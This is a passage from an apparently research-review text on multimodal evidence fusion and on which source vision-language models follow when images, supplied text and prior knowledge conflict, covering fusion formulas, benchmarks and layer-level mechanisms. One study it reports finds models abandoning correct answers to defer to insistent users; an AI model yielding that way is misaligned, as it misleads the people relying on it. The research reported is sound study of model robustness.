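Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, built Dempster's rule into a neural classifier. It is a late-fusion system with a fixed list of labels and a separate network for each modality, or "view". Instead of probabilities, each network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of the K answers. These amounts determine the belief bₖ in each answer and the undecided mass u:

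S = e₁ + … + e_K + K,  bₖ = eₖ / S,  u = K / S

The probability of answer k is (eₖ + 1) / S. With three possible answers, evidence of 40, 1 and 1 gives the first answer a probability of 0.91 and a u of 0.07. Evidence of 5, 5 and 5 gives each answer a probability of one third, and so does no evidence. But u is 0.17 when the evidence is balanced and 1 when there is none, so the classifier can distinguish the two.

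Han and colleagues then combine the modalities with Dempster's rule. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, writes the result in terms of evidence, which makes its behavior easier to see:

eₖ = eₖ¹ + eₖ² + eₖ¹ × eₖ² / K

The superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two modalities. An absent modality contributes zero evidence, while one that is present can only add evidence, whatever the other shows. Suppose the image gives 18 units of evidence for eagle and the text gives 18 for parrot. Each source alone has an undecided mass of u = 2/20 = 0.10. Combined, they give 18 units for each bird, and u falls to 2/38, or about 0.05. The probabilities are an appropriate 50/50, but the undecided mass is about half what it would be if one source were absent, even though the two sources contradict each other.

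*Compass* (2026), a paper on detecting cracks with several sensors, proves that every added modality reduces uncertainty unless the conflict is total, and presents this as a guarantee. Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, regard the same property as a flaw. They imagine two observers naming the color of a ball. One of them cannot distinguish red from green, but nobody knows this. If one says red and the other says green, hearing both should not make us more certain.

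Xu and colleagues therefore average the evidence instead of adding it, which gives

u = 2u¹u² / (u¹ + u²)

They present this as a method whose uncertainty rises under conflict. The formula does not support that, because it depends only on how uncertain each modality is, and not on whether they favor the same answer. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, point this out and propose discounting instead. They measure the conflict between two modalities as

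conflict = ½ Σₖ |pₖ¹ − pₖ²| × (1 − u¹)(1 − u²)

where pₖ¹ and pₖ² are the probabilities from each modality. The conflict is high only if both are confident and they disagree. Each modality then keeps a share of its belief equal to 1 − conflict, the rest becomes undecided, and the system averages the results. For the eagle and the parrot, the conflict is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, so each source keeps 27% of its belief. The table compares the three rules when both sources have 18 units of evidence for eagle and when one of them has 18 for parrot instead:

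| Rule | Agree: eagle | Agree: undecided | Disagree: eagle | Disagree: parrot | Disagree: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Averaging | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Discounting | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Bezirganyan and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and created conflicts by replacing one modality of a test sample with the same modality from a sample of a different class. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, to measure how well uncertainty distinguished altered samples from unaltered ones. Averaging scored between 0.35 and 0.54, and Dempster's rule between 0.36 and 0.72. Discounting reached 1.00 on one dataset of object photographs but only 0.53 on Scene15, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes. The modalities in Scene15 were already uncertain before the swap, so the measured conflict stayed low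 after it.

Xu and colleagues' own test of uncertainty does not contradict this. They added random noise to half of the test samples and found that uncertainty rose with the noise. Averaging does reflect noise, because noise reduces the evidence within a modality. Their method was also more accurate than Han and colleagues' method on conflicting samples, at 84.0% against 61.7% on a dataset of faces. But averaging may not be the reason, because Xu and colleagues also trained the networks to agree with each other, and Bezirganyan and colleagues found that the choice of fusion rule mostly had little effect on accuracy.

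Discounting can also discard good evidence, because it treats both sources as unreliable without identifying which one is wrong. If a sharp photograph contradicts a careless caption, the rule discards most of what the photograph shows. Someone who knew how reliable each source was could keep that information.

### Limits found since 2025

*Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of evidential uncertainty, u, which depends only on the total evidence and the number of answers and is therefore too low when the evidence is contradictory. Duan and colleagues tested existing methods on data where up to 60% of the samples had conflicting views, in both training and testing. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of two methods from 2025 fell by 16.0% and 14.3%. The accuracy of their own method, which gives less weight to a view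 that differs from the others, fell by 6.8%.

That remedy needs a third source. With one image and one text, each differs from the other by the same amount, so their conflict scores are equal and cannot show which source to distrust. To create a conflict, Duan and colleagues altered all but two of a sample's views, so two always belonged to the right class.

Usama and Jung keep Dempster's rule but report the conflict C as a separate warning. Their classifier recognizes emotions from combinations of speech, text, video and body signals, and its expected calibration error was 0.042, against 0.153 for a standard version. By their calculation, reviewing the 20% of samples with the highest conflict would catch 80% of the errors. But during training, Usama and Jung penalize low conflict on samples that the classifier gets wrong, so the networks learn to produce conflict wherever an error is likely,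 whatever its cause. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that most errors come from disagreement between modalities.

Other work questions whether the evidence amounts actually measure evidence. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that evidential models best meet their training objectives by concentrating the distribution on a single point, which would leave no uncertainty. In practice, regularization and early stopping prevent this, and the paper recommends treating the result as a rough proxy. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), the uncertainty of evidential models is supposed to reflect a lack of knowledge but often fails to shrink as they get more training data. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) finds that a network that outputs zero evidence for a training sample cannot learn from that sample. Moayedikia adds that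 two models can fit the training data equally well and still have different uncertainty, so the value of u partly reflects how the developers trained the model.

Moayedikia does not rely on u alone but checks it against held-out samples with known answers. The system outputs a set of possible answers, and the samples determine how large the sets must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Each combination of available modalities has its own threshold, so the sets still reach that rate on average when, for example, the audio is missing, provided that new inputs resemble the held-out ones. But the method does not separate inputs whose modalities agree from those whose modalities conflict. If 5% of inputs contain a conflict, the sets could miss the right answer in half of those cases and still reach 90% overall, as long as they contain it in about 92.1% of the others.

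## Which source wins when image, text and expectation disagree

Vision-language models have no explicit rule for weighing their sources, so researchers study what they do by making the sources disagree. Many papers conclude that models favor text. This is often true, but "text" can mean either the model's prior, much of which comes from text, or text supplied with the image, such as a caption or a report. A model may follow the image over one but not the other, so each conflict needs its own test. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) adds a third conflict, between the prior and supplied text. It cautions that a single detector can recognize all three even if models resolve them differently.

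### Altered objects, where the prior beats the image

The strongest evidence that a model's expectation can override an image comes from pictures of familiar objects with one detail changed. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave animals an extra leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and removed pieces from chessboards. They then asked five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) to count the legs, stripes or pieces. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the main test, which used the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were errors that matched the expectation, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. These made up about nine in ten of all errors.

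| Task | Correct (%) | Wrong, and the expected answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Parts of logos | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Stars and stripes of flags | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Marks in a patterned grid | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The last two tasks differ from the others. The illusion questions have only two possible answers, and half of the pictures show the illusion in its original form. In the grids, the expected answer comes from the neighboring cells, not from anything the model learned earlier. Over the other five tasks, accuracy averaged only 9.2%, and 87.5% of answers matched the expected number.

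These errors count as dominance only if the models could read the altered detail. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, it got the number of legs right 95% of the time. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took three small open models that almost always failed on the altered animals, and rebuilt each picture from the information left in the last layer of the language model. The decoder they used was trained only on ordinary pictures, so it was unlikely to add a fifth leg on its own. Two people examined the rebuilt pictures and found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of them. The altered detail had therefore reached the last layer, although a trained decoder may recover details that the model itself cannot easily use.

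The background of a picture seems to trigger the expectation. When Vo and colleagues removed it, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%. Most answers were still wrong, so the expectation is not the only problem. Some questions are also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

Telling the models to rely only on details in the image barely helped. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but even longer reasoning lowered it again. o3 did not reason at all on 36% of the questions. Given tools for cropping and enlarging the image, o4-mini used them on only 30% of the questions. Vo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but they infer it from the models' behavior, which could also come from a habit of answering easy-looking questions quickly.

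The size of the effect depends on the test. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models, 14 of them open, on similar pictures, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, which is still far higher than in the test by Vo and colleagues. People's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. Most of the models' errors again matched the usual count.

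*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gave models the original and altered pictures together and asked them to compare the detail that had changed. This helped some models, but others improved little or followed the prior even more often.

### Color questions, where the image often wins

With colors, models often make the opposite mistake and follow the image when they should answer from their prior. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five open models pictures of recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models were usually right when asked for the color of the strawberry in the picture. When asked what color a strawberry usually is, they were right 92–96% of the time with a red strawberry in the picture, but only 17.7–55.7% of the time with a blue one, because they reported the color in the picture. In tests by Vankadaru and DuTell,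 90–99% of the answers that followed the image against the prior changed when the image was removed, which shows that the image can cause such answers.

Li and colleagues found the same mistake even when the instruction was explicit. When they showed a model a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image, and asked for the main color of a watermelon's outer shell, it answered "red".

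One study collected 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge and asked models each question twice, once telling them to consider only the image and once telling them to ignore it. The six open models tested leaned toward prior knowledge on questions about counts, weights, and places or times, such as what surrounds the Eiffel Tower in a picture that puts it in a desert. They leaned toward the image on questions about color and size.

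The instruction hardly changed which answer the models ranked higher. On average, they ranked the right answer higher under both instructions in only 14.7% of cases, while random guessing between the two answers would give 25%. They followed the image when told to in 45.7% of cases and the prior when told to in 68.9%. These figures imply that the models ranked the same answer higher under both instructions about 85% of the time, so the question type and the picture affected the ranking more than the instruction did.

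It is not clear why color differs from counting. Li and colleagues suggest that models use what they can read directly from the picture but rely on the prior when the question requires further reasoning. A color is directly visible, while comparing the weights of a pencil and a basketball on a scale requires an inference. This does not explain why models followed the prior when the picture showed a desert around the Eiffel Tower, which is also directly visible. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) finds a similar division by subject, with images overriding expectations about physical properties most easily and those about science and mathematics least easily.

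Models do not always follow the image, even on color. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) showed three models grayscale photographs of objects and asked them to name the color of the object in the image. They answered "gray" only 15% to 23% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the models relied on expectation than it looks, because a person might also call a banana in a black-and-white photograph yellow, and the models were often wrong about the usual color when asked for it directly.

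When the image and the prior support the same answer, only a control picture can show which one the model relied on. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) used new drawings of well-known illusions. Two current models usually gave the answer that people give, and this answer changed when the experimenters reversed the parts of the drawing that create the illusion, so the models were responding to the image. For some figures, however, the models also reported the illusion in control pictures that do not produce it in people. One example is the Kanizsa figure, in which people see a shape that nobody drew. In these cases, the models probably recognized the figure and repeated what people say about it.

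### An image against a misleading text

The phrase "blind faith in text" comes from the second contest. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, took questions about images and had GPT-4o write a description for each one that supported a wrong answer. They gave ten models the image and the description together, with a warning that the text might contain errors. Their text preference ratio resembles the text-following ratio defined earlier, but it compares the model's final answer with the answers it gives from the image alone and from the text alone. These are the ratios for six of the models, in percent:

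| Model | Everyday photos | Documents | Mathematics | Website brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| Molmo-7B | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

Misleading descriptions reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on everyday photos from 79% to 29%, so "blind faith" in text describes it well. Claude Sonnet's accuracy was 67% without the text and 68% with it, so the phrase doesn't fit that model. In 23 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four tasks, the model followed the text more than half of the time.

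Which source a model follows depends almost as much on the task as on the model. Claude Haiku followed the text in most conflicts about photos but rarely in those about website brands. In the brand task, models see a screenshot of a web page and its code, where a fraudulent site can insert a false brand name. Most of the proprietary models resisted the false names well, but Molmo-7B lost about half of its accuracy.

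Misleading text can lower a model's accuracy even when its ratio is low. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% on photos, yet its accuracy there fell from 86% to 51%. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it misses cases where the text causes an error but the model doesn't repeat the text's answer.

Deng and colleagues also found that larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT followed the text less, at 74% for 13 billion parameters and 68% for 34 billion. Instructions had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image. Irrelevant passages from Wikipedia distracted the models less than passages that seemed related to the question.

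Text that argues for a wrong answer can also be very persuasive. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took questions that all eleven of their models had answered correctly from the image, then sent the models messages that repeated a wrong answer, gave reasons for it, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion. After one such message, the models gave the right answer only about half of the time on average, although some did far better than others. Text can therefore override an image that a model has read correctly. However, the messages do more than supply information, and a model that changes its answer may be deferring to an insistent user, as language models also do without images.

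### Models that follow the image against the text

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* shows that two models can differ widely on the same conflicts. Its dataset, CLEVR-CONFLICT, pairs images with statements that contradict them, and the researchers verified the right answers. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. A study of only one model would have found strong text dominance with LLaVA-v1.6 or strong image dominance with Qwen2.5-VL.

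Results for LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-v1.6, show why conflicts between image and expectation need separate tests from conflicts between image and text. This is the model family that answers "eagle" for the pirate's bird. In the strawberry test, a LLaVA-NeXT model correctly named a strawberry's usual color only 21.7% of the time when the picture showed another color. LLaVA-NeXT therefore follows images over its prior, sometimes too readily, and is text-dominant only when supplied text contradicts the image.

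In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) replied to Deng and colleagues that asking only about the image can reveal interference from the text but not from the image. They therefore paired images with false captions, such as a photo of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked four open models sometimes what the image showed and sometimes what the caption said.

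InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse when they had to report the caption, because the image interfered. Hua and colleagues call this a "blind faith" in the image. Qwen2.5-VL could report either source on most of the datasets, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it often gave the caption when asked about the image. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so the model may have relied on the caption because it was much easier to read.

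To examine difficulty more directly, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, gave five models the same problem as a picture and as text, but changed the text so that it led to a different answer. They measured each model's preference by subtracting the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the image. The result ranged from +56.8 points (favoring the image) to −85.1 points (favoring the text), depending on the model and task.

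The models tended to follow the text on simple problems and the image on complex ones. In one task, they had to say whether two points in a network were connected, using a drawing and a table of the connections. They tended to use the table when there were few connections, but most relied entirely on the drawing when there were 32 or more. For polynomials, they mostly took the roots from the formula when it was linear, but shifted toward the graph from the second degree on. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked the models which source would be easier to use, and the stronger models usually named the one they went on to follow.

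The models seem to favor the easier source more than any one modality. That would be reasonable if the easier source were also more reliable, but nothing in these problems indicates which source is right. The best answer is to report that the two disagree, as a few models did for some of the linear formulas.

### The same passage as text and as an image

In all of these tests, the image and the text differ in more than modality. A photograph of a dog and the word "cat" carry different kinds of information, and one kind may be easier for a model to use. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* removes this difference by turning a text passage into a picture of that text, so only the format changes.

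Its experimenters first had 13 models answer factual questions without any passage, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way five times out of five. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the answer, as text or as an image. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three of its attempts. The gap between formats is

G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

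where I is the rate at which the model follows the image and T the rate at which it follows the text. A positive value means that the image has more influence. On each of two datasets, nine of the 13 models had a positive gap, so most of them were more willing to give up their prior when the contradicting passage arrived as an image.

Many models had only a slight preference, with half of the 26 gaps smaller than five points in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, 43 points on the ConflictQA dataset, where it followed the passage two and a half times as often when the passage was an image as when it was text. Both LLaVA models leaned toward text on both datasets, while GPT-4o leaned toward images on one and text on the other.

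The experimenters then gave the models two passages at once, one as text and one as an image, which supported two different wrong answers. Here the order of the inputs often decided the winner. The table shows G for six of the models on ConflictQA:

| Model | One passage | Two passages, image first | Two passages, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +43 | +79 | +85 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15 | +2 | +63 |
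| GPT-4o | +10 | +4 | −19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4 | −69 | +74 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1 | −93 | +59 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −9 | −95 | −95 |

Swapping the order reversed the preferred format for eight of the 13 models on the ConflictQA dataset and for six on NQ-Swap. Most of the open models favored whichever passage came last, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B favored the image in both orders on NQ-Swap. Deng and colleagues found the opposite effect in Phi-3.5, which followed the text more often when the text came first.

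Image resizing and prompt wording also affect which source a model favors. Resizing images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does moved its gap for single passages on NQ-Swap from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's. Asking GPT-5.4 to consider both kinds of evidence together was meant to balance them, but it raised the gap from 2 to 71 when the image came first. Training on examples of conflict partly reduced the imbalance in one model.

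These results contradict the idea that models always trust text, but they do not show that models trust photographs, because the "image" in these tests is a page of writing. Li and colleagues compared ordinary pictures with sentences that stated the same thing, and the sentences had more influence. When told to follow evidence that contradicted their prior, the six models did so in 73.9% of cases when the evidence was a sentence and in 45.7% when it was a picture. The sentences had an advantage because they stated the answer outright, while the models had to find it in the pictures. Together, the two studies suggest that models do not discount a source merely because it is an image. Whether the source states the answer in words seems to matter more.

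### Adding sound

Some models accept audio as well as images and text. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten of these omni-modal models an image, a sentence and a sound recording that each depicted something different, and asked what the example was mainly about. Eight of the ten chose the image more than half of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, in 82% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. The two exceptions, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, chose the text in 52% of cases. No model chose the audio more than about a fifth of the time.

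The experimenters also tested the inputs in pairs. With only an image and a sentence, all ten models favored the image, including the two that had favored the text when there was also a recording. For those two, adding the recording changed whether the image or the text won, even though the recording itself hardly ever won. A model's ranking of modalities may therefore hold only for the combination of inputs tested.

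The question in this test has no right answer, because the image, the sentence and the recording are equally part of the example. Asking what an example is "mainly about" may also favor a detailed picture over a short sentence such as "the bird is squawking". So the results show a preference for images rather than dominance. The neglect of audio is more worrying, since a recording may contain something missing from both the picture and the text, such as an alarm.

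### What survives of the claim

The tests confirm that one source can override another, but they largely refute the claim that text always dominates. The clearest cases are those where the right answer is known and the model can read the evidence for it. In the counting tests, prior expectation outweighs a visible fifth leg. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT abandons correct answers about a photo because of a text, even though it has just been told that the text may be wrong. The strawberry test shows the reverse error, in which an image outweighs knowledge that the question explicitly asks for.

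Which source wins depends on the model, the task, the format of the evidence and the order of the inputs, and no study has found a rule that predicts it from these factors. Newer models may not share the text preference that researchers found in 2025. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, both lean toward images in the tests above. Developers therefore cannot correct for dominance by giving text less weight in every model, since that could strengthen an existing preference for images in a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5. They have to test each model on the kinds of input it will receive, and in more than one order, because a preference that depends on order can look stable if only one order is tested.

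## How models settle disagreements, and why one input comes to dominate

When two sources conflict, which one a model follows depends on how strong each is in that case. Three recent studies express this as a formula, one for conflicts between an image and the model's prior and two for conflicts between an image and supplied text. The formulas describe what models do, which may differ from what the evidence warrants.

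### Image clarity and prior strength

Vankadaru and DuTell studied conflicts like the pirate's eagle, in which a picture is paired with an unfinished statement and the model's prior favors a different completion from the one the picture supports. They collected 2,320 of these conflicts, but counted one as valid for a model only if the model gave the expected answer without the image, since otherwise there would be no prior to conflict with the image. Most of their results come from WHOOPS, a set of pictures that defy common sense, which supplied 391 to 425 valid conflicts per model.

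Their main measure is the margin:

margin = score of the image's answer − score of the prior's answer

Each score is the logit for the first token of an answer, which is the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The margin is the "eagle" score minus the "parrot" score, so it is positive when the model favors "eagle". Each one-logit increase in the margin multiplies the odds of "eagle" over "parrot" by about 2.7. Measuring the margin without the image gives the strength of the prior.

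With unaltered pictures, the image won 64% to 82% of the conflicts, depending on the model. Vankadaru and DuTell then added blur or noise and fitted this formula to the results:

log-odds(image wins) = a × log τ − b × π + c

Here τ is the clarity of the image, which for a blur of σ pixels is 1 / (1 + σ²), and π is the strength of the prior compared with the average. The weights a and b and the constant c differ between models. For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. Suppose the model follows a sharp image 73% of the time. A 3-pixel blur lowers this to 57%, a prior one logit stronger lowers it to 68%, and both together lower it to 52%.

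Both weights were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. In the eleventh, Gemma-3, the effect of the prior was uncertain. Adding an interaction between clarity and prior strength did not improve the predictions, so the two effects seem to be independent. The product rule has the same additive form, because multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. But Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the models give each source the right weight.

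They did check that the prior itself affects the decision. When they added a few words before the statement to make the expected answer more or less likely, the decisions of three LLaVA models shifted as predicted, even though the picture stayed the same.

The formula leaves out most of what decides an individual conflict, so it predicts single cases poorly. Clarity and prior strength together explain only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of prediction error, in conflicts not used for the fit. The AUROC for predicting whether the model follows the image is between 0.60 and 0.71.

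The effect of clarity is also easy to miss in an experiment. Three of the models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels, which removes most of the blur from a large original. For these models, *a* was close to zero when Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the originals, but 0.31 to 0.33 when they blurred the pictures after shrinking them.

When the inputs were changed in tests of three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all three followed the image more often when it was clearer. The evidence on the prior is less direct, because the estimates use prior strengths measured in open models.

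### The object that contradicts the prior

Most of the image's influence comes from the object that contradicts the prior. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, while graying out an equal area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. In ten of the eleven models, editing the object had more effect than editing everything else in the picture. The frontier models still gave the answer shown in the image in 83% to 91% of cases when given only a crop around the object, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size.

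Making the object more visible generally does not correct the error. Vankadaru and DuTell predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would help, but the prediction failed in all nine models they tested. Enlarging the object did not help either. Cropping the picture to the object corrected fewer answers than it spoiled, so the image's win rate fell in eight of the nine models. Restoring the object helped only when the picture had been heavily blurred, and then it raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 percentage points.

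These results may apply mainly to pictures with one odd object. Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the test with three LLaVA models on NaturalBench, which asks yes/no questions about ordinary photographs. There, editing the object had about as much effect as editing everything else. The "prior" on these questions was mostly a bias toward answering yes or toward answering no, rather than knowledge about the object.

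### From the image to the answer

To find where a model uses the image, Vankadaru and DuTell ran it on a color picture and on a gray copy, which contains less evidence. They then reran the color picture, replacing the model's internal activity in one group of layers with activity from the gray run. If this lowered the margin as much as the gray picture did, the replaced activity had carried the evidence.

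In the first layers, overwriting the activity at the image tokens reproduced the whole effect, while overwriting it at the position where the model produces its answer had no effect. In the last layers, the answer position mattered more. The switch came at 53% to 74% of the network's depth, or around layers 17 to 24 of a 32-layer model. It must happen somewhere, because the evidence starts in the image and ends in the answer. The new finding is that it happens in the second half of the network in all eleven models, even though they take in images in different ways.

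Attention heads, which move information between positions, then carry the evidence into the answer. For each model, Vankadaru and DuTell selected the 20 heads that contributed most to the answer supported by the image and replaced each head's output with its average. In seven of the eight designs, the image then no longer prevailed in 4% to 25% of the cases where it had before, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads from the same layers. Most of these cases did not change, so the selected heads are only part of the mechanism.

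Tripling the heads' deviation from their average output made the models follow the image in 12% to 33% of the conflicts where they previously had not. But the heads had been selected on WHOOPS, and on a second set of conflicts, amplifying them worked better than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models. Amplifying them also made the models stop following the image in some conflicts where they had followed it before.

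Evidence from the image reaches the answer by the same route whether the image agrees or conflicts with the prior, so the models seem to have no separate mechanism for resolving conflicts. In a conflict, the prior sometimes outweighs the image's evidence after that evidence has reached the answer.

### Relative uncertainty and the balance point

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the relative uncertainty ΔH described earlier, studied images that conflict with supplied text. They propose that a model tends to follow the source for which its uncertainty is lower, and that a fixed preference for images or text shifts this tendency.

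They tested this with drawings of colored shapes and texts that gave a different color for the same shape. They made the drawings harder by adding other shapes or partly covering the target. They made the texts harder by stating the color indirectly, for example as the color of a morpho butterfly's wings.

All six models followed the text steadily less often as it became more uncertain relative to the image. The balance point, the relative uncertainty at which a model follows each source half the time, was below zero for the Qwen models and near or above zero for the LLaVA models.

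Suppose the entropy of a model's answer is 0.2 from the text alone and 0.6 from the image alone, so ΔH is −1. A model with a balance point of 0 will usually follow the text, but one with a balance point of −1.2 will follow the image more often than the text, even though it is three times as uncertain about the image.

Zhang and colleagues also decoded the leading answer at each layer, as if that layer were the last. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the lead switched between the image's answer and the text's answer an average of 1.43 times in cases near the balance point and 0.71 times in other cases. Switches were rare when the text was about a different shape and so did not contradict the image. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, the version of the study published at the ICML conference in 2026, places the switches in the middle to late layers. It also finds that training a model to prefer one source generalizes to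 new conflicts if the training examples are near the balance point, but not if one source is clearly stronger in them.

Zhang and colleagues' account fits fairly well with Vankadaru and DuTell's. In both, the outcome shifts gradually as a source gets weaker. The layers they identify also roughly match, since the lead could hardly settle before the image's evidence reaches the answer position.

However, they measure strength differently. Zhang and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty about each image, while Vankadaru and DuTell use the amount of blur, which is the same whether an eagle fills the picture or is barely visible. But ΔH depends only on the ratio of the two entropies, so values of 0.1 and 0.3 give the same ΔH as 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is much less certain in the second case. This loses some information, because the balance points moved slightly toward zero when both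 sources were more uncertain.

### A biased Bayesian rule

A gradual shift does not show whether a model blends its sources or picks the stronger one each time. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, compared the two possibilities. They start from the product rule and add a weight for each modality:

log-odds(text's answer over image's answer) = π₀ + β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V

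Here π₀ is the model's preference when it has only the question, e_T is how far the text alone shifts this preference, and e_V is how far the image alone shifts it. If both weights β are 1, the formula is the product rule. With π₀ = 0, e_T = 3 and e_V = −2, the product rule gives +1, which favors the text. If β_T is 0.6 and β_V is still 1, the result is −0.2, which slightly favors the image.

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on four open models using 2,765 conflicts, degrading sources by blurring images and replacing words in texts. They fitted the weights to cases with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict the models' preferences when both were degraded. The rule explained 69% of the variation in Gemma3's preferences and 80% to 86% in the other three models. A rule that follows only the more confident source explained 45% to 61%, and the unweighted product rule 48% to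 72%. So the models blend their sources, but with biased weights. The same weights predicted preferences almost as well when the researchers instead blacked out parts of the images and made the texts less relevant.

The rule explains how one model can favor images on one task and text on another. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 with undamaged inputs. The last column is the product of the other two, and a value above 1 means that the text contributes more to the decision:

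| Dataset | Strength of text evidence relative to image | Weight on text relative to image | Contribution of text relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (DocVQA) | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photos (VQAv2) | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes (RealworldQA) | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

Qwen3.5 gives images more weight than text on all three datasets. It still favors the text on real-world scenes because the text alone has almost three times as much effect there as the image alone. Across all models and datasets, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Barua and colleagues attribute this to the text stating the answer outright, as it also did in Li and colleagues' tests. "Blind faith in text" may therefore often be a response to text that is easier to use than the image.

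A model can fit the formula perfectly and still let a false caption override a clear photograph. Like entropy, the "evidence" in the formula reflects how much a source affects the model, not how reliable the source is.

The fit is much better than the 3% to 10% that Vankadaru and DuTell report, although the two figures measure different things and are not directly comparable. A likely reason is that Barua and colleagues measure how the model responds to each individual image. They also predict how strong a preference is, while Vankadaru and DuTell predict only which side wins.

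Barua and colleagues did not vary the prior separately, so their rule is less well tested for conflicts like the pirate's eagle. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested both kinds of conflict. When six models estimated a marker's position from an image and a text, they gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would. When shown objects in unexpected colors, the models reported the color in the image for 64% to 79% of clean images. But a Bayesian prediction based on each model's own prior failed a calibration check, so the experiment could not show whether the models gave the prior the right weight.

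### How joint training favors one modality

The formulas do not explain where a model's weights come from. Earlier research on multimodal classifiers, which learned all their modalities together from the start, suggests one way training can produce an imbalance.

Giving a network more kinds of input can make it less accurate, even though it could in principle learn to ignore the extra input. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) showed this in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* On Kinetics, a dataset of videos showing 400 kinds of human action, a network that used only the images was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and motion data lowered it to 70.0%. The networks with added inputs did better on the training videos but worse on new ones. One cause was that the networks learned from each modality at a different rate, so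 by the time a network had learned what it could from the images, it had started to memorize details of the sound that did not carry over to other videos.

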